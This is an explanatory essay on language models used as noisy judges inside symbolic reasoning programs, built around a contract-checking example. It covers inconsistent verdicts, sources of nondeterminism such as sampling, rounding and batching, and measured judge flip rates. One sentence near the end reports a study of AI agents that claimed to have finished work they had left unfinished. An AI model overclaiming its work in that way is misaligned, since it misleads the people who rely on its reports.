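# Language Models as Noisy Judges inside Symbolic Reasoning Loops

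## What a symbolic program expects when it asks a model for a verdict

Programs that reason by exact rules sometimes need a fact that their own steps can't produce. They can get it from an *oracle*, a component whose answers the program accepts without checking. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) gives a small example in which a solver has to find three prime numbers whose product is 76. An established solver failed when the problem included a full logical definition of "prime". The paper's prototype replaced the definition with calls to a separate routine that reports whether a given number is prime, and it finished in under a second. The prototype uses the routine's answers without any information about how the routine works.

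A routine that tests for primes is an ideal oracle because it is always right. Language models let programs ask questions that nobody has written a routine to answer, such as whether a contract clause is unfair or whether a robot's log shows that it followed an instruction. A *judge* is a model that a program uses as an oracle to evaluate or verify something. A *verdict* is a single answer from the judge that the program acts on; it may be a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two candidates. A *symbolic loop* is a program that repeatedly applies exact rules, uses verdicts to choose its next step, and stops when some condition holds.

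### A contract checker with forty questions

Suppose a company screens its suppliers' contracts for terms such as uncapped liability, which means there is no upper limit on the damages a party may have to pay for breaking the contract. The company's checker splits each contract into 40 clauses and asks a model, for each clause, whether liability is uncapped. The rest of the checker is exact logic.

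Lawyers and researchers have already written the question. CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts, has expert labels for 41 types of clause. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints the question for uncapped liability: "Is a party's liability uncapped upon the breach of its obligation in ..." According to an accompanying note, lifting the cap for one kind of breach, such as a breach of confidentiality, also counts. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, turned 38 of the 41 types into yes-or-no questions about single clauses, the form the checker uses.

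In one pass, the program sends clause 1 to the judge, gets a "no", drops the clause from its list of risks, and never looks at it again. The same happens with clauses 2 to 16. Clause 17 limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, except for breaches of confidentiality. That exception makes "yes" the right verdict. If the judge returns "yes", the program records that clause 17 is uncapped and searches the contract for other clauses that adopt its terms. Clause 31, an indemnity, does, so an exact rule records that clause 31 is uncapped too. The program then moves on to clause 18. It stops once it has 40 verdicts (a stricter version would stop at the first "yes"). If it has recorded no uncapped clauses by then, it approves the contract. Otherwise, it sends the contract to a lawyer with a list of the uncapped clauses.

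The judge can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* passes something wrong, which here means answering "no" for a clause that is uncapped. A *false reject* fails something right, such as when the judge answers "yes" for a clause with an adequate cap. A false reject wastes ten minutes of a lawyer's time. A false accept may do much more harm, and nobody will review the clause because the program has discarded it.

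### Proposing an answer and being the check

Many programs combine a model with exact methods without depending on the model for a verdict. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a tool that asks a model for loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Useful invariants are hard to find, but an exact verifier can test them. The tool sends every suggestion to the verifier, so a bad one only wastes a round. In *SymStep* (2026), a system for logic puzzles, the model picks which possibility to explore, while an exact routine works out the consequences and keeps inconsistent facts away from the model.

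*Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) describes AutoExe, a tool that uses a language model as the checker. Symbolic execution normally analyses a program by following each path through it with symbols in place of numbers, then asking a theorem prover whether some property holds at the end of the path. AutoExe asks a language model instead. In one example, a path multiplies x by y, given that x is no larger than y, and the question is whether the result always exceeds y. GPT-4 correctly answered that it does not, giving x = 1 as a counterexample, but there was no prover to catch a wrong "yes". Li, Meng and Duck accept this openly and call models "approximate" oracles. In return, their tool can deal with unbounded loops and outside libraries, which provers handle badly. The contract checker makes the same trade-off. A noisy judge threatens the result directly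 only in programs like these, where the model is itself the check.

In software testing, a test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a systematic review of 83 peer-reviewed studies, distinguishes between a model that generates an oracle and a model that acts as one. For a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, a model might write the assertion that the year 1900 must return "false", which the computer then runs on every test, or it might look at the function's output and judge it directly. In 65 of the studies the model generates something that another mechanism then checks or runs, in 16 it is the judge, and in the remaining two it validates an oracle that came from elsewhere. An assertion that a model wrote can be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way every time and a programmer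 can read it, neither of which is true of a direct verdict. Twenty of the 83 studies report flaky or nondeterministic behaviour.

Mughal and Bilal also distinguish how a verdict is produced from the grounds for defending it. The term "LLM as a judge" describes only the procedure. The contract checker's verdicts are fairly easy to defend or dispute because its question includes a written definition that a lawyer can argue from. If the checker asked whether a clause was "unfair" without defining the term, its verdicts would depend on whatever the model had learned in training. The review warns that such an oracle can be wrong without any sign of error.

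*Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (Bembenek, 2025) argues more generally that developers of mixed systems simply chain model calls and symbolic algorithms together, and so lose the guarantees of the symbolic part. One reason is that data changes meaning as it passes between the two. The checker's rules treat "uncapped" as a symbol with a fixed role, but the model treats it as an English word, and nothing ensures that it interprets the word as the rule writer intended. The paper's other main point is that when a model guesses and an exact verifier checks, the model may repeat a mistake even after receiving a counterexample, which a symbolic guesser would not do. The loop can therefore keep making model calls forever without progress, even when there are only finitely many candidates.

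That second objection does not apply to the contract checker, which always finishes after 40 calls. The problem is that it finishes even when its verdicts are bad. Bembenek proposes letting a symbolic algorithm take every step and using the model only to suggest which step to try next, so that the whole system keeps the algorithm's guarantees. This is attractive where a symbolic algorithm could in principle do the job alone, if slowly. No such algorithm exists for reading a clause and deciding how it affects liability, so the checker cannot limit its model to suggesting steps.

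### Three assumptions

The checker's rules are sound, meaning they derive only true conclusions from true facts. This guarantee extends to the final approval only if three assumptions hold: each verdict is correct, the same question always gets the same verdict, and verdicts on related questions do not contradict each other.

The last two matter separately only because the judge can be wrong, since a judge that was always correct would satisfy them anyway. If its errors are stable and consistent, the program reasons correctly from a mistaken reading of the contract, but if they are not, the program has no single reading to work from.

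Models return incorrect verdicts often enough to notice. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) ran four models over the 510 CUAD contracts and compared the output with the expert labels. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 reported 11.8% of absent clauses as present and missed 11.6% of those that were present. For Google's gemini-3-flash, the rates were 19.1% and 4.5%. The paper calls reporting an absent clause a "false acceptance", because the model accepts the claim that the clause exists. In the contract checker, where an uncapped clause is a defect, the same mistake is a false reject. These rates are averages over 41 clause types in whole contracts, so they transfer only loosely to single clauses. If they did transfer, and a contract had 37 capped clauses and three uncapped ones, a lawyer using gpt-5.2 as judge would get about four needless flags. If the misses were also independent, the list of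 flagged clauses would omit at least one uncapped clause in roughly three such contracts out of ten.

An average score can also hide poor performance on the clause type a user cares about. Liu and colleagues broke down the scores of two models from 2025 by clause type, and both scored near zero on uncapped liability. The scoring was strict, since a model had to reproduce the whole passage that the experts had marked, and both models are now old.

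Polgreen and colleagues show where a solver needs an oracle to give the same verdict every time. Their solver records each answer as an equation stating the oracle's value for that input. They require the oracle to be *functional*, meaning that the same input always yields the same output. If the oracles are functional and supply only such equations, no problem can be both satisfiable and unsatisfiable, and no later call can overturn a result. If an oracle instead answers "prime" for 19 on one call and "not prime" on the next, the solver's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the definitions make the problem both satisfiable and unsatisfiable.

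The contract checker has this problem when a supplier sends back a revised draft. If 39 of the clauses are unchanged, the program repeats 39 questions word for word, and any difference in the verdicts comes from the judge. Setting the model's *temperature* to zero is the obvious precaution, but it does not make verdicts fully repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word), and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 appeals on which the judges had split two to one, and asked models 20 times at temperature zero which party should win. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cases were deliberately hard and the models date from 2024, but newer models also give inconsistent verdicts.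 *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four models compare chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one standard benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10%.

A programmer can enforce repeatability by storing the first verdict and reusing it whenever the same question returns. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) calls this a cached-response oracle and analyses it alongside one that draws a fresh response on every call. The cache makes the oracle a function of the question, which removes the solver's contradiction but doesn't make the verdict any more likely to be correct. If the first verdict on clause 17 was wrong, the program keeps it, and asking again yields no new evidence. Fresh responses would provide that evidence, but they also allow the disagreements that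 the cache prevents.

A cache also doesn't help with different questions that are logically connected. In the pass described above, the program derived from clause 17 that clause 31 was uncapped. When it later asks about clause 31 on its own, the judge may well answer "no", because that clause doesn't mention unlimited damages. If it does, the program's facts include both that clause 31 is uncapped and that it is not. In classical logic, the program could derive from this contradiction both that the contract deserves approval and that it does not, though paraconsistent logics block that step.

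*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives an earlier example of this type of contradiction: an older question-answering model affirmed that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet. Judges that score and compare answers can contradict themselves in more ways. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines two: a judge may score one answer above another but not prefer it in a direct comparison, and it may call A and B equal, B and C equal, but A and C unequal. A loop that sorts candidates by pairwise comparison relies on neither happening. Yes-or-no answers can also conflict when the question is framed in different ways. The logic system in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses separate prompts to ask whether an answer can be verified and whether it can be refuted, and a model can say yes to both.

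Two answers that seem to clash can both be correct, though. CUAD has a separate question about whether a contract caps liability, and the correct answer to both questions is "yes" for a clause like number 17, which has a cap and an exception. A rule that treated the two questions as opposites would report a contradiction even though the judge had made no mistake.

### Errors that vary and errors that persist

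Whether the program can correct a wrong verdict by asking again depends on how often the judge gets that question right. A *varying error* is a wrong verdict on a question the judge usually answers correctly. A *persistent error* is a wrong verdict on a question the judge gets wrong more often than right, so taking a vote over many calls only confirms it.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) gives a clear example of model errors that persist when a question is repeated. The paper uses a mock statute on spacecraft crews, which requires pilots to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 and over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of the 68 scenarios wrong. Each of the seven was run ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong, so repetition would not have exposed the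 errors. By April most of the errors had gone, although the model's name was the same and no change had been announced. Simpson, Kozak and Doake sell a rule engine that competes with models on such tasks.

GPT-5-mini behaved differently on the same statute. On five of the harder scenarios, its answers varied, and it was right in one run out of three. If it is right only a third of the time on such scenarios, a majority vote over many runs will almost always be wrong. Three runs are too few to tell whether its true rate was above or below one half.

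*CEDAR* (2026), a system that turns instructions for robots and other agents into small automata by asking a model many yes-or-no questions, handles the two kinds of error separately. It reconciles inconsistent answers in a cache and relies on the environment to expose systematic mistakes, since a failed plan shows that some answer was wrong. The contract checker has no such feedback. After a false accept on clause 17, the company may learn of the mistake only when somebody breaches confidentiality and a claim follows.

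## Why the same question can get different verdicts

When the contract checker sends the model a question about clause 17, the model generates its response one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate routine, the sampler, uses the scores to pick one. The software appends that token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. If the prompt calls for reasoning before the verdict, this cycle may run several hundred times before "yes" or "no" appears. Two runs of the same question can diverge at any step, either because the sampler picks at random or because the scores differ slightly.

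### Random picks

The sampler gives a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only plausible tokens and "yes" scores one point higher. The sampler picks "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0 it skips the formula and picks the highest-scoring token. A judge at temperature 1 would therefore give the less likely verdict on this question in about one of every four calls, even with the sampler working as intended. The default temperature for Anthropic's models is 1.0.

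A programmer can also keep the randomness and make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, and its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent" outputs. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, promises only its best effort and returns a code that customers can use to check whether the configuration behind the model has changed. Anthropic warns that even a temperature of 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic. The companies don't guarantee identical results because neither the seed nor the temperature controls the scores.

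### Rounding

Computers store the scores, and all the numbers behind them, in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Results that need more digits are rounded, so the order of operations can change an answer that would be the same either way in ordinary arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from September 2025, gives the example (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20, where 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros. Storing 0.1 + 1e20 exactly would take 22 significant digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the computer rounds the sum to 1e20 and the subtraction leaves 0. In 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20), the large numbers cancel first and the answer is 0.1.

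Language models mostly run on a much coarser format, BF16, which uses 16 bits per number and only seven for the digits after the leading 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, these two orders gave the same result.

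### How other people's requests change the sum

Rounding alone would not make results vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to keep its hardware busy. Yuan and colleagues give another common explanation, thread scheduling, in which a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and adds up their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation on good evidence. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, and the operations that generate text hardly ever add numbers in order of arrival.

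*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains how batch size can change a result, using a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a GPU with two processors. When the row is alone in its batch, the software splits it so that neither processor sits idle, and computes (a+b) + (c+d). When the batch has four rows, both processors have enough work without splitting, so each takes whole rows and computes a+b+c+d from left to right. If the numbers are 1, 0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 and every step is rounded to BF16, the total is 1.0078 when the row is alone and 1 when it is batched with the others. Real software usually carries more digits through the intermediate sums, so the differences are smaller, but they occur throughout the model.

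The server's output is predictable given the full list of requests, but it looks random to the company that sends only clause 17. The company can't see how many other requests are on the server, and that number changes as requests arrive and finish. No content passes from one customer's request to another's.

The batch also affects results in less obvious ways. Servers split long prompts into chunks and keep a store, called the KV cache, of intermediate results for text they have already processed. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model which reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 groups its sums differently from one that reads all 150 at once. The contract checker's 40 prompts probably open with the same instructions, so the server may reuse stored work for one call and recompute it for the next. Hardware and number format also affect results. *Greedy Decoding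 Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching small models between BF16 and another 16-bit format on the same hardware changed the output for between 49% and 100% of prompts, even though the models always chose the most probable token.

### From a last digit to a verdict

A tiny change in token scores alters the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) ran five open models at temperature zero in batches of different sizes. When two runs had produced the same text so far, batch size changed the next token at only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. The top two scores were close much more often at the steps where the token changed than at other steps.

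A single changed token can change the verdict, because the model generates everything after it from a different text. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question in which one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The runs picked different words and went on to different chains of reasoning. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B on an empty and a busy server. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost nothing matched after the first difference.

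Repeated runs have more chances to diverge when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Chu and colleagues measured a divergence rate of 0.48% per step for the same Llama model on mathematics problems. If that rate held throughout, runs of a 200-token explanation would diverge somewhere about 62% of the time. A judge that answers in a single token has only one chance to diverge, and only if "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues found that results varied most in models trained to reason at length. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of nine percentage points. That is fewer than three problems, because the competition has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

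Most differences in the generated text don't change the final answer. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the answer on 33, while accuracy stayed at about 94%. The model probably looks more consistent on arithmetic than it would on other tasks, since many wordings lead to the one correct number. On clause 17, it could easily start from the cap of one year's fees in one run and conclude "no", then start from the confidentiality exception in another and conclude "yes".

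Researchers are less sure how much of the variation in commercial judges comes from rounding. Ayyagari's judges changed verdicts at temperature zero on a cloud service, but the study did not isolate the causes, so Ayyagari treats rounding and batching as hypotheses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls them the probable reason two OpenAI judges still contradicted themselves at temperature zero, though less often than at 1.0. The evidence from open models is direct, because researchers can change the batch and keep everything else the same.

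### Fixing the order

For its essay, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the parts of the software that add numbers in a batch-dependent order, and all 1,000 completions came out identical.

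The replacements are *batch-invariant kernels*. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. It is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. In the four-number example, a batch-invariant kernel would compute (a+b) + (c+d) every time, even when splitting the row only adds work. A language model needs these kernels for three kinds of operation that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). Attention is the hardest to make batch-invariant because its sums grow with the text. Ordinary software might divide a sum over 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250, then use a different number of parts when the batch changes. The lab fixes the size of the parts, so the same sum always splits into three parts of 256 and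 one of 232.

Fixed kernels are slower because they can't adapt to each workload. In a separate timing test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 after the lab improved the attention kernel. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, soon built on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, also from September 2025, reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

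Gond and colleagues object that deterministic mode slows every request in a batch, even if only one customer wants repeatable output. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. With all requests in deterministic mode, SGLang lost between 24% and 36% of its throughput on jobs where no user was waiting.

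Their own system, LLM-42, first generates a run of candidate tokens with the fast kernels, in whatever batch is on the server. It then checks them by replaying them through the same model in a pass of fixed size, which always does the sums in the same order. If both passes agree on every token, LLM-42 releases them. If they first disagree at, say, the twentieth, it keeps the first 19, takes the twentieth from the replay, discards the rest and resumes from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the replay, since small differences could change a later token. The replay is quick because the model can process known tokens in parallel, while it has to generate new ones one at a time. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

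The replay's token is no more correct than the one it replaces, since both come from valid roundings of the same calculation. LLM-42 uses the replay's token because it can be reproduced. Chu and colleagues reduce the computation by checking only steps where the top two tokens are close. They checked 19% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B, but had to check half for a reasoning model because it had more near ties.

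### The state of late 2026

Xin and colleagues traced much of the remaining slowdown to how the serving software selects kernels. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant when used alone, but the software selects which kernel to run, and with what settings, based on the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch can influence that selection and fixes them before the server starts. On two models running across four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the worst ratios come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the server could clear them, but the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent on two workloads where the researchers held the queue steady.

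They also rebuilt LLM-42 for a direct comparison. On live requests, LLM-42 was slower than Detent even when only 2% of traffic needed determinism, and its typical response took about four to five times as long when all traffic did. On long documents with no user waiting, LLM-42 was slightly faster when at most a fifth of requests needed determinism. Detent's speed depends on tuning it to the expected traffic, which takes ten to twenty minutes per workload. In the worst mismatch tested, settings tuned for short chats made long documents take four times as long.

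Others reach a similar result by keeping the batch at a constant size. Zhao and colleagues fill the empty places with dummy requests, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5% to 7% for a related method, compared with more than 100% for vLLM's batch-invariant mode. These figures mix throughput with waiting time and come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that repeatable inference no longer has to slow a server by a third. However, the methods with lower overhead are research systems. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* (late November 2026) describes the feature as in beta, and SGLang leaves its deterministic mode off by default.

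Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the built-in modes work as their names suggest. They varied the batch, how long prompts were split into chunks, whether stored text was reused, and whether the model read a passage or generated it, then checked whether the scores matched bit for bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every case. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every category. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change a token, and the researchers do not call these results bugs, but a company that relies on such a mode should test it on its own model.

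Vosti is a serving program with a machine-checked proof that two requests with the same prompt and sampler state get identical scores and tokens for as long as both run. The first half of the proof shows that scheduling and stored text never change the input a kernel receives for a request. The second half shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order on that input, whatever else is processed alongside it. The guarantee assumes a fixed model, configuration and machine, and a compiler and GPU that behave as specified. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

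### What a repeatable judge is good for

A company that runs an open model on its own server can use one of these systems to get the same verdicts on the unchanged clauses of a revised draft, without storing the earlier verdicts. Customers of a hosted model can't install such a system and depend on what the provider offers.

Repeatability also makes errors easier to investigate. Suppose the checker approves a contract, and a year later someone brings a claim over clause 17. A log would preserve the reasoning that led to "no", but a repeatable judge also lets an engineer test what caused that verdict. She reruns the question, confirms that the same text comes back, then deletes the sentence about the cap and runs it again. If the verdict changes, she knows that her edit caused the change rather than the load on the server. An outside auditor with the same deployment could repeat the test and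 compare the results bit for bit.

Making a verdict repeatable, like caching it, does not make it more likely to be correct. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. Suppose the judge's verdict on clause 17 varies with server load and is right nine times out of ten. Once the order of the sums is fixed, the verdict will be either always right or always wrong, and fixing the order does nothing to select the right answer. A second call then tells the programmer something new only if they raise the temperature and vary the seed. SGLang's deterministic mode allows this and still reproduces the same answer whenever a seed is reused.

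The guarantee also covers only the exact prompt. If someone rewords the question about uncapped liability, even without changing its meaning, the model computes different scores from the first token of its answer, and a close verdict may change. A new model version changes the scores for every prompt at once, and users of hosted models may have no choice about when that happens. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. A company that loses its judge this way can't rerun it to check the verdicts it has stored.

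## How often model judges contradict themselves and how often they are wrong

Suppose an engineer sends the question about clause 17 to the judge ten times and gets "yes" seven times and "no" three times. The *flip rate* is the share of repeated identical calls that do not return the most common verdict, in this case 30%. For N calls:

flip rate = 1 − (calls that return the most common verdict) / N

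With two possible verdicts, the flip rate can't exceed 50%, where the judge is as random as a coin toss. A third verdict, such as "tie", raises the maximum to 67%. Two passes over the same contract will differ at a rate higher than the flip rate, because either pass may produce the less common verdict. If f is the flip rate on a yes-or-no question, two calls disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 42% for clause 17.

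When engineers compare whole passes, they also have to allow for luck. In the earlier example, about three of a contract's 40 clauses were uncapped. A program that ignored the text and answered "yes" to a random 7.5% of clauses would still agree with itself on 86% of them from one pass to the next. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

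Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the random program. If a real judge answered "yes" as rarely as that program and gave the same verdict on 38 of the 40 clauses in two passes, its raw agreement would be 95%, but its alpha would be only about 0.64. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.8. Alpha also works for more than two passes, and when the verdicts are scores, it can count a three-point gap as a worse disagreement than a one-point gap.

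### Repeating the same call

*The Coin Flip Judge?* gives flip rates for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On each of 29 tasks, the judge chose between two responses 50 times at temperature 1.0. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task. At temperature zero, with ten trials per task, the mean fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

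These figures probably overstate how often identical calls differ. The study shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so a judge that favored the first response would change its verdict even with no randomness in the model. If the temperature-zero trials used the same shuffling, order may also explain part of the disagreement that remained there. The response pairs were also deliberately close in quality, which made them hard to judge.

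The same study drew small samples from the 50 trials to see how many calls it takes to match the judge's majority verdict across all 50. A single call matched it 86.6% of the time, and three calls matched it about 90% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 calls. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 calls. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it used the judge's own majority as the target. It estimated that a 100-question benchmark would contain 13.6 "incorrect outcomes", but this figure counts every minority verdict as a mistake, even though the majority may be wrong.

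Instability is just as concentrated in a larger model at temperature zero. Ayyagari ran Google's gemini-2.5-pro ten times on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts for comparing chatbots, and measured a flip rate of 4.9%. Among comparisons whose verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%, which implies that about one comparison in eight produced all the flips. The top-ranked models were the same in all ten runs because most of the noise averaged out. This averaging doesn't help a symbolic loop, which acts on each verdict separately.

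*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge reads two chatbots' conversations and picks a winner or declares a tie, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. The models were steadier when deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. The contract checker's task is closer to this second one, because it also requires a yes or no answer about what a text contains.

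Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that switching off random sampling made the summary verdicts less accurate. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, so this result gives little reason to avoid temperature zero.

All the models in these three studies are out of date. More recent figures exist for Claude Opus 4.8, although it is no longer Anthropic's newest model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used it to judge whether AI agents that had left work unfinished admitted this, didn't mention it or claimed to have finished. The model judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 (91.1%). The average flip rate was 2.3%.

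Some judges from 2026 are less stable. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 (86.6%). The paper also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes on a set of chemistry answers, Jev's verdict changed at least once on 2.9% of items, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With such a judge, a programmer could use the probabilities to identify unstable questions without paying for repeated calls.

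### Changing the order or the wording

Repeating an identical call can't reveal that a judge's verdict depends on something irrelevant in the prompt, such as the order of the responses, because the prompt never changes. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, on 100 comparisons. No judge changed a verdict when the comparisons were repeated in the same order, but swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026, and swapping the order still changed about 14% of verdicts.

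Judges contradict themselves more often when the candidates are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, taking every pair in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When all six came from one model, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. A program that generates several candidates with one model and asks a judge to pick the best relies on this harder kind of comparison. Because each order ran only once, at the default temperature, these rates combine the effect of order with random changes in verdict that can occur even when the order stays the same.

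Feng and colleagues report that people contradicted one another on 33% of the harder pairs, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the human rate measures disagreement between different people who were each given one of the two orders, while the model's rate measures how often it disagreed with itself.

One of their remedies was to have a model write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, and contradictions fell by 16%. They conclude that a judge's criteria otherwise change from one pair to the next. Defining terms in the question, as the contract checker does for uncapped liability, should help in the same way.

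Rewording has been tested less. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten tasks, running each prompt 20 times on each of two judges. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 pairs of task and judge. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since two batches of 20 identical calls can easily have different majorities when the judge is split almost evenly. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a correction that separates the effect of wording from the randomness of individual calls. It also finds that a judge can become more stable under repetition while becoming less stable under rewording, so neither test can replace the other.

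### Consistent and wrong

If a question has one correct verdict, the error rate is at least as high as the flip rate, because the correct verdict can't be more common than the most common one. On clause 17, three of the ten verdicts were "no". The correct verdict is "yes", so the error rate is 30%, but it would have been 70% if "no" had been correct. Even when the flip rate is zero, the error rate can be 100%, since ten identical verdicts may all be wrong.

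Feng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rankings. Correct verdicts on six answers would fit a single order from best to worst, with ties allowed. On the harder pairs, an average of about four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per question would have to change to fit any such order, so at least about that many were wrong. The true number could be much higher, because verdicts that ranked the answers exactly backwards would also fit a single order.

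Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges at temperature zero and found that a very repeatable judge can still be a poor one. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on repeatability, where 1 is perfect, the highest of the judges they reran. Yet it chose the response in the same position about 69% of the time, although each response appeared equally often in both positions. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct choice, it matched the label 64.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models in the comparison date from February and March 2026 and have since been replaced. The researchers also switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those scores may understate the models' ability.

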